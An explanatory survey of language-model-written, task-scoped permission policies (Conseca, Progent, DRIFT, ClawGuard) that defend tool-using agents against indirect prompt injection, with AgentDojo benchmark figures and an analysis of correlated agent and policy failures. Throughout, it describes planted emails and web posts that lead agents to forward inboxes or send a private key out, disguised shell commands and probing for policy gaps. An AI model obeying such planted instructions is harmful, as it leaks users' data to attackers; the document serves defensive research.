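# Permission policies that language models write for each task, and whether they fail together with the agent

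## What is a task-scoped permission policy, and why let a language model write it?

A task-scoped permission policy is a set of rules stating which actions an AI agent may take while it works on a single user request. An agent here is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop. It reads the request, asks for a tool to be run, reads the result and picks the next step. Agents can manage a mailbox, make bank transfers or edit code. Since 2025, several research groups have proposed having a language model write a separate policy for each request and ordinary software enforce it. The proposals respond to a weakness in how agents process text.

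### The agent loop and indirect prompt injection

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes the agent's loop formally. The user's request is the first observation, o₀. At step i, the agent produces an action from the previous observation, cᵢ = A(oᵢ₋₁). The action is usually a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. The surrounding software runs the action in the environment, and the result becomes the next observation, oᵢ = E(cᵢ). The loop ends when the agent declares the task finished or reaches a step limit. Earlier observations stay in the agent's memory, so a sentence it read at step 1 can still affect a call at step 10.

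Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise unread email. The assistant calls the function that reads the inbox, and the result, o₁, contains a dozen messages. One of them, from a stranger, tells the assistant to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. The model receives the user's request and the stranger's message as text in the same context, with no formal marking to separate instructions from mail. If the model follows the stranger's instruction, c₂ is a call to the email-sending function with the outside address as recipient. The assistant may then deliver the summary as well, in which case the user may never notice, as Shi and colleagues observe of a similar example.

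In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, to redirect it. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on Bing's GPT-4 chat, among other systems. They argued that giving a language model retrieved text blurs the line between data and instructions, so processing an untrusted page comes close to executing untrusted code. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's account and can deliver the instructions just by sending an email.

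### A check outside the model

Developers can train models to ignore such instructions, or run a detector over incoming text, but both defences depend on how a model interprets hostile text. Another defence is to put software, called the enforcer, between the agent and its tools. The stranger's message can still change which call the model produces, but the enforcer compares the call's function name and typed arguments with the rules, then allows or refuses it. The message itself is not an input to that comparison, so if the rules don't permit sending mail, a call to send mail fails however well the attacker phrased the request.

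Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, treat the tool call as the natural place to decide what an agent may do, and they connect it to three older ideas in computer security. Complete mediation means checking every access at the point of use. A confused deputy is a program that holds real authority and uses it for someone who lacks it. The misled email assistant fits this description because it has the user's valid credentials, so a check of credentials alone would let the forwarding through. Least privilege, which determines what the rules should allow, means that a program should hold only the permissions its job requires. An agent that summarises email needs only to read it, and an agent limited to reading cannot send the inbox anywhere, even if the injection has completely taken over its plan.

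### Why fixed rules fit badly

An agent's job changes with every request. It has to send mail when the user writes "email Alice an update", but when the user only wants a summary, an attacker could use the same function to send data out. Safety depends on the function's arguments as much as on the function itself. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) argue in *Contextual Agent Security* that nobody can judge an action's safety without knowing its context. In their talk on the paper, they gave the example of a medical result, which a patient may want to send to a doctor but not to a manager. A fixed rule has to cover both cases, so it will be too broad for one or too narrow for the other.

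The researchers measured this roughly, using an agent running on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 20 file and email tasks, averaged over five trials. Without any policy, the agent completed 14.0 tasks. Under a fixed policy that forbade every change to files or mail, it completed none, because every task involved writing something. A fixed policy that forbade only deletion allowed 12.2 tasks, but it also let the agent forward mail in response to a planted message. Policies generated separately for each task allowed 12.0 and refused the forwarding, except when the user had told the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails, where forwarding in response to the same message was arguably what the user wanted. The experiment is small, the researchers invented the tasks themselves, and a competent administrator would write something between the two fixed policies, so the results illustrate the problem better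 than they measure its size.

### The argument from scale

If every request needs its own rules, security experts would be the ideal people to write them, as Tsai and Bagdasarian grant, but nobody can employ an expert for each request that a general-purpose assistant receives. The number of tools is also growing. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools.

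Users could instead decide on each call themselves, through confirmation prompts. The best figures on this come from coding. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts in the company's coding agent, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. A high acceptance rate proves little by itself, because most commands are harmless. The later post also describes a controlled test in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one plainly dangerous command among their routine prompts, and 13.6% of them refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The exact rates deserve some caution, because the testers were not working on their own code and Anthropic published the figures to support replacing prompts with its own automated check. These caveats less easily explain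 the decline over a session.

The same post reports that users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent laid out for approval, against 3% of individual permission requests. This difference favours asking users to review more at once, less often. A policy that a user reviews once, before the task starts, looks more like a plan than like an individual permission request.

That leaves the language model, which Tsai and Bagdasarian call the "next-best proxy" for the expert. Given a new request for a summary, it can work out that the task requires reading but not sending, and write rules that allow only that. It can do this for every request, which would be too many for any team of people to handle.

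### Writing the rules and enforcing them

Only the enforcer in these systems is deterministic, though "deterministic" is the word their designers use most. Given the same policy and the same call, the enforcer returns the same answer every time. But the policy comes from a language model that turns the request into rules, and two runs on one request may yield different policies. The enforcer applies a bad policy as reliably as a good one. If the model allows sending to any address in case the user wants the summary by email, the enforcer will allow the stranger's forwarding call every time. Shi and colleagues acknowledge a "fundamental tension between automation and deterministic enforcement" once a language model constructs the policy.

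A language model can also rule on calls as the agent proposes them. Anthropic says that in the coding agent's auto mode, calls outside a list of safe ones go to a language model classifier, which reads the user's messages and the proposed call and decides whether to allow it. With a task-scoped policy, the model makes its judgement earlier. In the simplest designs, it finishes writing the policy before the agent opens any email, and an ordinary program then makes the final decision on each call.

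### Who the attacker is

Nearly all of this work assumes an honest user and hostile tool outputs. In the notation above, o₀ is benign and the attacker may control any later observation, but cannot change the model or its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). Tsai and Bagdasarian trust slightly more information. Their policy writer also reads some trusted context, which developers assume attackers cannot alter, such as timestamps or folder names. The developer decides what this context includes.

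Some harms fall outside these assumptions. A message can make the assistant write a false summary without any forbidden call. A product listing can likewise tilt the agent towards one of several legitimate sellers, a case that Shi and colleagues explicitly leave out of scope. Honest users can also submit an attack unknowingly. Greshake and colleagues describe attackers who trick people into pasting text with hidden instructions. The policy writer would then read those instructions as part of o₀, the only input assumed to be trustworthy.

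### How AgentDojo keeps score

Many of the published results on such policies come from one benchmark, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It has four simulated workplaces with working tools and dummy data. Each workplace has user tasks, such as paying a bill or summarising appointments, and injection tasks, which are the attacker's goals. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same workplace and plants the attack where outside text would naturally appear, such as in the body of an email. The 2024 release had 629 such pairs. Version 1.2.1 has 949, according to *SecOPD* (2026).

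| Suite | User tasks (2024) | Attacker goals (2024) | Pairs (2024) | Pairs (v1.2.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 | 560 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 | 949 |

All the growth was in Workspace, which rose from 38% to 59% of the pairs. An average over all pairs therefore gives office tasks more weight than it did in 2024.

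AgentDojo reports three metrics. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent solves when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of pairs, each made up of a user task and an injection, in which the agent still solves the user's task. Attack success rate is the share of those pairs in which the attacker's goal is achieved. Debenedetti and colleagues originally counted a run toward utility under attack only if it had no adversarial side effects. *SecOPD* counts any run that solves the user's task and notes that the metrics can overlap, so a run that writes the summary and leaks the inbox may count toward both utility under attack and attack success rate.

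Code decides whether an attack succeeded by checking the simulated environment afterwards, for example to see whether an email was sent or money was moved. An attack counts only if it achieves the attacker's full goal. *Render Before Reading* (2026) separates this strict count from a relaxed one that includes attempts with wrong or incomplete arguments. Under the strict count, if the enforcer blocks a misled agent's call, the agent gets the same score as one that ignored the injection. The attack success rate of a protected system therefore measures how often both layers failed, but not how often the agent did.

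Attack success rates should be reported alongside utility, because a system that refuses everything is perfectly secure but useless. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that, on the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a detector called PIGuard cut the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attack from under 10% to 0.0%, but also cut benign utility from 89.5% to 54.4%. Newer models resist that 2024 attack fairly well without any defence, so a low success rate on one of them is weak evidence that a defence works.

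Baselines also differ between studies of the same model, so a reduction is meaningful only against the baseline from its own study. For undefended GPT-4o, Debenedetti and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 47.7% with their strongest single attack, Shi and colleagues 39.9%, and Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, 57.7%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also found that a fairly simple filter, a language model that strips suspicious text from tool outputs, reduced the standard attack's success rate on GPT-4o to zero. They took this as a sign that the benchmark's attacks are weak and called for stronger ones. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise warns that simple tasks can give a "false sense of security".

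The original benchmark already included a crude version of the task-scoped policy, called a "tool filter". Before the model sees any untrusted data, it chooses which tools the request needs, and the filter removes the rest. On GPT-4o this cut attack success to 7.5%, largely because many user tasks only need tools that read data, while the attacks need tools that write it. The filter fails when the necessary tools can't be known in advance. It also fails when the tools needed for the task are enough to carry out the attack, which Debenedetti and colleagues found in 17% of their cases. Rules about arguments, such as who may receive an email, are meant to address this second failure, but writing them takes finer judgement than listing tools.

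AgentDojo does not use language models for scoring because an injection strong enough to redirect the agent might also redirect a model that grades it. The same concern applies to a model that grants permissions. In the main *Progent* experiments, GPT-4o was both the agent and the policy writer, and Tsai and Bagdasarian ended their May 2025 presentation by listing the trustworthiness of generated policies as an open question. The enforcer is deterministic, but it applies whatever rules it receives. If those rules tend to be too permissive on the same requests where the agent goes wrong, the enforcer would add much less protection than its determinism suggests.

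## How is a user's request turned into enforceable rules?

To turn a request into rules, the system first gathers the inputs for the policy writer, the language model that produces the policy. The developers' prompt specifies what the rules must cover. The model then returns rules in a format that ordinary code can parse, and the enforcer checks every tool call against them. If a call fails the check, the system reports the refusal to the agent, asks the user or stops the task.

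Four systems from 2025 and 2026 turn requests into rules in different ways. In Conseca, which Tsai and Bagdasarian built around a Linux assistant, the policy has one rule for each tool function. Progent, from Shi and colleagues, uses separate rules to allow and to forbid calls. *DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has the model predict the sequence of calls that a task will need. *CLAWGUARD* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the model list the web domains, file paths and commands that the agent may use.

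### What the policy writer reads

In all four systems, the model writes its first rules before the agent calls any tool, so it has no tool results to use at that point. Every model gets the user's request, but the other inputs vary by system. Progent adds only the list of available tools, and DRIFT's planner similarly gets the functions it can plan with.

Conseca's policy writer also receives each tool's documentation, a few examples of good policies, and the trusted context. In the prototype, which handles files and email, the trusted context consists of the users' email addresses and email categories, the names of all files and directories, the username, the time, and the date. It excludes the bodies of emails and the contents of files.

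The extra information makes tighter rules possible. If a user asks the assistant to email her team, a model that knows no addresses can at best allow every address at the company. Tsai and Bagdasarian note that a developer who trusts the addresses from a monitored domain can get a policy that allows only the team's address. But an email address can be long enough to hold an instruction, and outsiders choose their own addresses. Each item the developer adds to the trusted context makes the policy more accurate but also gives an attacker another possible route to the policy writer. Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest that in Conseca, users could set coarse boundaries for this context instead of the developer.

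Zhao and colleagues' ClawGuard uses the agent's own model to write the rules. It inserts a rule-writing prompt into the agent's context while that context holds only the system prompt and the user's message. The same model therefore writes the rules and later reads the hostile web page they are supposed to guard against.

### One rule for each tool function

For each tool function, a Conseca policy specifies whether the function may run during the task, a condition its arguments must meet, and a rationale in plain English. The condition can be as simple as a pattern that limits deletion to files in the temporary directory.

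Tsai and Bagdasarian illustrate the format with a user, Alice, who asks the assistant to go through her unread work emails and answer the urgent ones. The trusted context contains the usernames and addresses and identifies Alice as the current user. The model returns a rule that allows the email-sending function to run if the sender is Alice, the recipient's address is at work.com and the subject contains the word "urgent". The rationale given is that the task involves urgent replies. A second rule blocks the email-deleting function entirely, because nothing in the task requires deletion.

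The conditions are regular expressions, patterns that each describe a set of strings. When the agent proposes a command, the enforcer looks up the rule for that function. If the rule forbids the function, the enforcer rejects the command immediately. Otherwise it tests each argument against its pattern and runs the command only if all of them match. If a planted message persuades the agent to email an outside address, the enforcer rejects the command because the recipient doesn't match its pattern. It rejects a command to delete an email without checking the arguments, because the rule forbids that function.

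The rule in this example checks the sender, recipient and subject, but not the body. An email to a colleague could therefore contain the text of the whole inbox and still pass if its subject included "urgent". Some of this gap is unavoidable, since the policy writer can't know in advance what a good reply will say.

The rule is also broader than its rationale. According to the rationale, the recipient must be one of the work users in the email list, but the pattern accepts any address at the work domain, listed or not. A user who approved the policy based on the rationale would expect a narrower rule than the one enforced. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts, perhaps automated ones, to confirm that rationales and conditions agree, and they suggest that structured rationales might one day allow a formal check. They also suggest replacing regular expressions with a simpler language of prefixes,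 suffixes and comparisons, which would make it easier to see what a rule permits.

### What the twenty-task trial showed

In the trial described earlier, the agent completed an average of 12.0 tasks with Conseca and 12.2 under a fixed ban on deletion.

The agent failed six of the twenty tasks even without any restrictions. Four of them needed more than 100 commands, the prototype's limit, and the other two were too complex for such a basic agent. Only the remaining fourteen could show whether a policy made the agent less successful. With Conseca, the agent finished twelve of these in most of its five runs. It failed the other two, which involved reading emails and writing notes or summaries into a file. Tsai and Bagdasarian explain that the policies blocked steps that the task didn't strictly need, such as creating an empty file before filling it, and that the agent didn't find another way.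 A more capable agent might have found one.

The comparison with the fixed ban on deletion, a near tie between 12.0 and 12.2, deserves less weight because it is hard to interpret. The agent failed the same two tasks under that ban, and the researchers give the same explanation for both policies, although creating a file deletes nothing. They also list a task to remove duplicate files as completed under the ban, without saying how.

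The security test used a single planted email, in which an employee asked for all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to be forwarded to an address at the same company. The internal address made the test harder, because a rule that only kept mail inside the company would have allowed the forwarding. The policy had to depend on whether the task called for forwarding at all, and the policy writer allowed it only for the task of acting on urgent emails. With no policy, the agent forwarded the messages even when the user had only asked it to categorise email.

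The test used only one email and one model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, so it can show that the mechanism works but not how often it would fail. Nobody tried to write an attack that the policy would allow. Tsai and Bagdasarian call the results preliminary and say that a proper evaluation would need tasks and contexts from real applications.

### Allow, forbid and default denial

Progent gives the policy writer a more precise language. Each rule has an effect (allow or forbid), a tool name, conditions on the tool's arguments, and a fallback that determines what happens after a refusal. The conditions can compare values, test whether an argument appears in a list, check the length of an array or match a regular expression, and the writer can combine them with "and", "or" and "not".

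The enforcer applies a policy to a call as follows:

1. It selects the rules that name the tool in question.
2. It puts the forbid rules ahead of the allow rules.
3. It goes through the rules in that order, substituting the call's actual arguments into each rule's conditions.
4. It stops at the first rule whose conditions all hold. A forbid rule blocks the call, and an allow rule lets it run unchanged.
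5. If the conditions of no rule hold, it blocks the call.

Shi and colleagues also state the result as a logical formula. Let Pₜ be the policy's rules for tool t, and let v be the arguments of a particular call. Write E for a rule's effect and e(v) for the claim that its conditions hold for those arguments. Then:

P permits t(v) ⇔ (for every rule in Pₜ, if E = forbid then not e(v)) and (for some rule in Pₜ, E = allow and e(v))

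Suppose a policy allows the email function when the recipient is at work.com and forbids it when the message has an attachment. A message to a work.com address without an attachment passes because only the allow rule applies. If the agent adds an attachment, both rules apply, and the enforcer blocks the message because it checks the forbid rule first, regardless of the order in which the model wrote the two rules. A message to an outside address without an attachment matches neither rule, so the enforcer blocks it by default.

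Because tools are denied by default, the agent gets stuck if the model omits one that the task needs, and the user notices. If the model instead allows a tool that the task doesn't need, the mistake can persist, because nothing visible happens until an attacker uses the tool.

To produce the first policy, Shi and colleagues give a language model the tool definitions and the user's query. They instruct it to drop every tool irrelevant to the query and restrict the arguments of the rest. The model returns these restrictions in JSON Schema, a standard for describing valid data in the JSON format. Model providers already format tool calls in JSON, so an existing software library can test a call against a rule. Language models have also seen a great deal of JSON in training, and the researchers report that they write it correctly without special tuning, but a correctly formatted rule can still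 name the wrong recipient.

With GPT-4o as both agent and policy writer, these first policies alone cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 2.5%. The researchers had already allowed the harmless read-only tools by hand, so the model's rules mattered mainly for the tools that send, pay or change something.

Some requests contain little information about which actions the task will need. In Shi and colleagues' main example, the user asks the agent to do the week's tasks listed in a particular email from Alice. The request justifies only a search for that email, so the first policy allows only a search with Alice as the sender and the right subject line. Alice's list turns out to require reading recent mail and posting to Slack, which the agent can't do until the policy changes. Conseca can't change a policy during a task, so its policy writer has to guess which actions will be needed.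 When the user asked the assistant to do what the urgent emails said, Conseca's policy allowed it to forward emails. This gave anyone who could send an urgent email some control over the agent, but a narrow policy would have made the task impossible.

### An expected sequence of calls

Conseca and Progent check each call in isolation, so a rule that permits one email to a colleague also permits a hundred. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge this gap and give flooded inboxes as an example. They would like policies that cover whole series of actions, such as a rule that the assistant may reply only to senders who asked for a response. Such policies are harder to write because an agent can reach the same goal through many different sequences of actions, of any length.

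DRIFT's rules do take the order of function calls into account. In this system, by Li and colleagues, a language model called the Secure Planner breaks the request into subtasks and explains which functions would help. It then lists the shortest series of function calls that would complete the task. For each function, it also fills in a JSON Schema-style checklist of the required parameters and any earlier functions that their values depend on.

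If a user asks for a flight from Paris to London, a planted instruction to book a flight from London to New York would use the same booking function, so a plan that listed only functions would allow it. The checklist catches the change because it records the cities. It would also reveal a second booking, even between the right cities, if the plan contained only one.

The dependencies handle values that the planner can't know yet. For example, a booking may need a flight number that only a search can supply, so the checklist can list the search as the source instead of giving the number. This keeps the plan usable, but the value then comes from a tool result, where an attacker may have planted something.

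During the task, DRIFT adds each proposed function to the list of calls so far, compares that list with the plan and checks the parameters. A call that fits runs immediately. If a function departs from the plan, the next step depends on whether a language model labels it read, write or execute, based on the function's description. "Execute" covers interactions with outside parties, including sending email. Unplanned reads go ahead. For an unplanned write or execute call, DRIFT gives a language model the user's query and the planned and actual call sequences, and asks whether the agent is still working on the user's task. If the answer is yes, the call runs and is added to the plan; otherwise, the system asks the user.

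Only the comparison with the plan is deterministic. Once the agent leaves the plan, a language model decides during the task on the calls that could do the most harm. Li and colleagues accepted this because strict plans blocked too much legitimate work. When they held a GPT-4o-mini agent to its first plan on AgentDojo, its benign utility fell from 63.55% to 43.22%.

Labeling an action as a read also carries some risk. Fetching a web page looks like reading, but the address the agent requests can contain private data, which then reaches whoever runs the site. A policy with a list of permitted addresses would catch this, while a general exemption for reads would not.

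### Lists of domains, paths and commands

Rules about functions work best when each function does one thing. Many agents have a function that runs shell commands, and a single call to it can read a password file, erase a directory or contact a server, so the enforcer can infer little from the function's name. Zhao and colleagues designed ClawGuard for OpenClaw, an agent framework that can run shell commands. ClawGuard's rules describe the resources a call would touch.

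The model is prompted to return a JSON object with three fields. The first lists the web domains that the task must contact and those that it must not. The second does the same for file paths. The third covers commands, with separate lists for the framework's own tools and for shell commands, plus a list of categories, such as file deletion, that always require the user's approval. The model is also instructed to leave out any permission that the task doesn't require and, when the need is unclear, to choose the user's approval over automatic permission.

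The user then sees the proposed rules and can edit them before they take effect. ClawGuard combines them with fixed rules, such as a ban on reading stored credentials, that neither the model nor the user's edits can override.

For each call, the enforcer extracts every tool name or command, file path and domain and checks each one against the allow and deny lists. An item that matches a deny list is denied, even if it also matches an allow list. An item that matches only an allow list is allowed, and one that matches neither is ambiguous. The enforcer blocks the call if any item is denied, sends it to the user if none is denied but at least one is ambiguous, and otherwise lets it run without interruption.

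Omissions do less harm with the ambiguous category than under default denial. If the model omits a permission, the system asks the user, and the task can continue if the user agrees. But the user has to answer, and an attacker's call can reach them just as a legitimate one can.

Zhao and colleagues give an example in which a user asks for a summary of three recent posts on a website, saved to a file in a reports folder. The task's rules allow the web page, the reports folder and the tools for fetching, reading and writing, and deny shell commands. The third post contains a planted instruction to send the user's private login key to an outside server. The misled agent proposes a shell command to send the key. The task's rules block the command because they deny shell commands, and the fixed rules also block it because they deny access to the folder with the key. The agent then writes the requested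 summary.

This example is an illustration, not a measured result, and its rules are somewhat broader than the task. The user named a single output file, but the rules allow access to the whole folder. The allowed web address is one page, but the researchers report that the enforcer also accepts other addresses on the same domain, so the match must be looser than the entry suggests. Both choices are reasonable for getting the work done, but they show how easily a rule that looks exact can cover more than the user asked for.

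Shell commands are also hard to check because the same command can be written in many ways. An attacker can encode it or split it into fragments that the shell joins together, and a text pattern that recognises the plain version will miss these. ClawGuard looks for signs of disguise, removes the simpler disguises before the comparison and sends heavily disguised commands to the user. Progent needs this less when a tool takes a typed argument, such as a recipient, because the enforcer can compare the value directly.

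Zhao and colleagues also measured how well the generated rules fit legitimate work. They tested five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on three sets of tasks without attacks. The table shows the share of the unprotected agent's performance that remained with the rules in place, averaged over the five models.

| Type of task | Every approval request refused | Up to three approvals per task |
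|---|---|---|
| Operating system (AgentBench-OS, 166 tasks) | 88.8% | 94.9% |
| Web browsing (WebArena, 812 tasks) | 78.5% | 91.7% |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Lite, 300 tasks) | 94.9% | 98.8% |
| Average | 87.4% | 95.1% |

The rules fitted worst on the web, where a task can lead to pages that nobody could have listed beforehand. The policy writer's ability may also matter. When every approval request was refused, GPT-5.4 lost 8.1% of its performance and DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 21.6%. The researchers suggest that stronger models write more precise rules. That is plausible, but each model was both agent and policy writer, so a weaker agent that made unnecessary calls would have produced the same pattern.

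The overhead of these systems depends mostly on how often they call a model after the rules are written. ClawGuard increased token use, the amount of text models process, by about 5% on completed tasks. According to Li and colleagues, DRIFT used 2.37 million tokens on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0.82 million for the undefended agent. DRIFT's total includes both the planner and a model that inspects tool results for planted instructions. Tsai and Bagdasarian estimate that writing a Conseca policy can take seconds per task, and they propose storing policies for common situations.

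### When the enforcer refuses a call

When Conseca refuses a command, it returns the rule's rationale, which the prototype adds to the agent's prompt so that the agent can choose a different command. After ten failures in a row, the agent gives up and reports that it could not complete the task.

In Progent, the fallback can stop the agent, ask the user or return an error message. Shi and colleagues use the error message by default, which contains the reason for the refusal, a suggestion to try other tools or arguments, and the user's original request. In their example, a planted email leads the agent to try to send the inbox to an attacker. The enforcer blocks the call, and the agent reads the error message and then posts the summary the user wanted.

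Explanations of this kind help uncompromised agents recover from overly strict rules, but they also reach an agent that is still following an attacker's instructions. That agent learns which argument caused the refusal and can try again with one that fits the rule. Retrying doesn't help the attacker if the rule is tight enough that no permitted argument serves the attacker's purpose, but if the rule is loose, the explanation can direct the agent to a permitted argument that does.

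DRIFT and ClawGuard ask the user about unresolved cases. ClawGuard pauses the agent until the user answers or a time limit passes, and treats silence as a refusal. Li and colleagues counted every request to the user as a refusal in their experiments, and Zhao and colleagues did the same in their security tests. Their attack success rates therefore apply to a user who never approves anything. Shi and colleagues instead imitated a careless user in their main tests by having the system accept every proposal to widen the policy. Differences in attack success rates between these systems therefore reflect both the quality of the rules and the assumed behaviour of the user.

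Review of the whole policy before the task starts is standard in ClawGuard and optional in Conseca and Progent. Tsai and Bagdasarian hypothesise that policies fitted to the context would cause users far less confirmation fatigue than policies that ignore it, but they have not tested this because their prototype doesn't interact with users. The systems also differ in how easy their policies are to review. A list of folders and websites is fairly easy to read, but a regular expression is hard for most people to check, so they depend on the model's own explanation of it.

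### The four designs side by side

| System | What the policy writer reads | What it writes | Can the rules change during the task? | Who approves? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conseca | Request, trusted context, tool documentation, example policies | For each function: whether it may run, a condition on its arguments, a rationale | No | Nobody by default; developers can ask the user to approve the policy before the task |
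| Progent | Request and tool list | The tools that the task needs, with restrictions on their arguments | Yes, after tool results | Software accepts changes that only narrow the policy; the user or an automatic setting decides on expansions |
| DRIFT | Request and available functions | An expected sequence of functions, with a parameter checklist for each | Yes, when an approved deviation joins the plan | A language model for unplanned write and execute calls, then the user if the model objects |
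| ClawGuard | System prompt and request | Allowed and denied domains, paths and commands, plus categories that need approval | No, but the user can approve individual calls | The user, for the rules at the start and for ambiguous calls later |

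## What does it mean for the agent and its policy to fail together?

In all four designs, an injected instruction leads to a harmful call only if the agent issues the attacker's call (event A) and the policy permits it (event B).

B can be checked even when A doesn't occur. Once the policy exists, anyone can test whether the enforcer would allow the call the attacker wanted, such as an email sending the inbox to an outside address. The probabilities below are shares of a set of attack episodes, each combining a user's request, a planted text and an attacker's goal.

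### The product and the covariance

The usual argument for a second layer of defence multiplies the failure rates. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the standard arithmetic: if two safety measures each fail 10% of the time, both fail together 1% of the time. This holds only if the failures are independent. The general formula has a second term:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) + Cov(A, B)

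The covariance, Cov(A, B), is the rate at which the two failures occur together minus the product of their separate rates, so the formula is always true. If the failures are independent, the covariance is zero, and the policy permits the attacker's call as often in episodes where the agent issues it as in episodes where the agent doesn't. If the policy permits the call more often when the agent issues it, the covariance is positive and the failures are correlated.

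The covariance can also be negative. For example, a policy writer might be strictest about payments, and the agent might be easiest to mislead on those same tasks. Both layers would then fail together less often than the product of their separate failure rates.

The agent and its policy can't fail together more often than either one fails. If the policy permits the attacker's call in 5% of episodes, at most 5% of attacks can succeed, however strongly the two failures are correlated. An estimate of the joint risk therefore needs to establish both how often the policy permits the attacker's call and whether it does so in the episodes where the agent attempts that call.

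Policies can be too loose even without an attacker. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) tested language models that translated written access policies into Rego, a rule language for authorisation software. When the models wrote the rules directly, they omitted the ownership condition from 60% of the policies that needed one, and the status condition from 44% of the policies that needed one. They also often wrote a default refusal where the original policy called for an explicit prohibition. The faulty rules compiled without errors. Those policies were for general access control, so the percentages don't carry over to task-scoped policies, but they show that P(B) can be well above zero without an attacker.

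### Shared input, shared model and shared ambiguity

The agent and the policy writer can fail together because the same hostile text reaches both. An attacker might plant an instruction in a file name that the policy writer reads as trusted context, or in a tool result that it reads before updating the rules. Using a different model for each role may not help much. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) argues that when agents vote on a decision, diversity among them doesn't remove a common failure if they all use the same faulty evidence.

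Even if the policy writer never sees the hostile text, it may be the same model as the agent, or a close relative. Suppose a model tends to treat any address at the user's company as safe. It is then more likely both to forward mail to a planted internal address when it acts as the agent and to allow every internal address when it writes the policy. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) raises the same problem for coding agents whose work other agents test. Giving the tester a separate context removes some of the correlation, but the tester and the coding agent may still share training data and biases. The paper treats it as an empirical question whether separate contexts are enough or separate models are also needed.

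An ambiguous request can also make the agent and the policy writer fail together. If a user asks the agent to do what a document says, the agent has to decide which of the document's instructions to follow, and the policy writer has to decide which tools those instructions might require. If both interpret the request broadly, an attack in the document gets through, even if the two models are unrelated and the policy writer's context contains no hostile text.

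*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives "read a file and follow its instructions precisely" as an example of such a request. The paper tested this with CaMeL, a defence that fixes the agent's plan from the user's request before untrusted data arrives. When CaMeL was rerun with its policy checks off, two attacks succeeded on this request because the agent had written a loop that read the file and carried out each instruction. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

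The same paper reports that four separately built defences, all of which track where data comes from, failed on much the same few benchmark cases. In one, the user asked for a payment but left its details to a document. This supports the idea that some requests are hard for any defence, although another case counted as a failure only because the benchmark scored a verbatim quotation of hotel reviews as a successful attack.

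### A worked example

Suppose an agent issues the attacker's call in 40% of episodes and the policy would permit the call in 5%. If the failures are independent, the attack succeeds in 40% × 5% = 2% of episodes.

Now suppose the planted text also reaches the policy writer, and that in half of the episodes where the text misleads the agent, the policy also permits the attacker's call. The attack then succeeds in 40% × 50% = 20% of episodes, ten times as often as before.

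This increase has two parts. The first comes from the policy's higher overall rate of permitting the call. If the policy still permits the call in 5% of the remaining episodes, that rate is now 40% × 50% + 60% × 5% = 23%, and independent failures would give 40% × 23% = 9.2%. The covariance adds the other 10.8 percentage points. A developer who multiplied 40% by the 5% measured on requests without attacks would miss both parts.

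Attackers can also gain without influencing the policy. Suppose that any of ten goals would satisfy the attacker, that the policy permits each with a probability of 5%, and that the attacker can find out which ones it permits. If the ten permissions are independent, the policy permits at least one goal with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The agent still issues the chosen call 40% of the time, so the attack succeeds in about 16% of episodes.

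In this version, the risk rises because the attacker aims at a gap in the policy, not because the agent's mistakes loosen the policy or the policy's gaps make the agent easier to mislead. The calculation assumes the gaps are scattered. If a single loose rule opened all ten goals together, the attacker would find an opening only 5% of the time, and the success rate would return to 2%. An attacker who can't see the policy would also have to guess where the gaps are or try repeatedly, as attacks optimised against a particular defence do.

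### Programs that failed on the same inputs

Engineers faced this problem long before language models, in N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions on the same input and uses the majority answer. Aircraft makers and railways adopted related schemes with two programs, as in the slat and flap control on the Airbus A310. Engineers expected these designs to improve reliability because they assumed that programs written separately would also fail independently.

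Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared their answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

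The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But at least two programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply about 127 such tests, so joint failures were about ten times as common as expected.

The shared mistakes came from the problem itself. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers at limited numerical precision. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a line, handled only one of the two angles that show it, zero and 180 degrees. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared in versions from both universities, so a shared teacher is an unlikely explanation. The researchers also did not think the specification had caused these faults.

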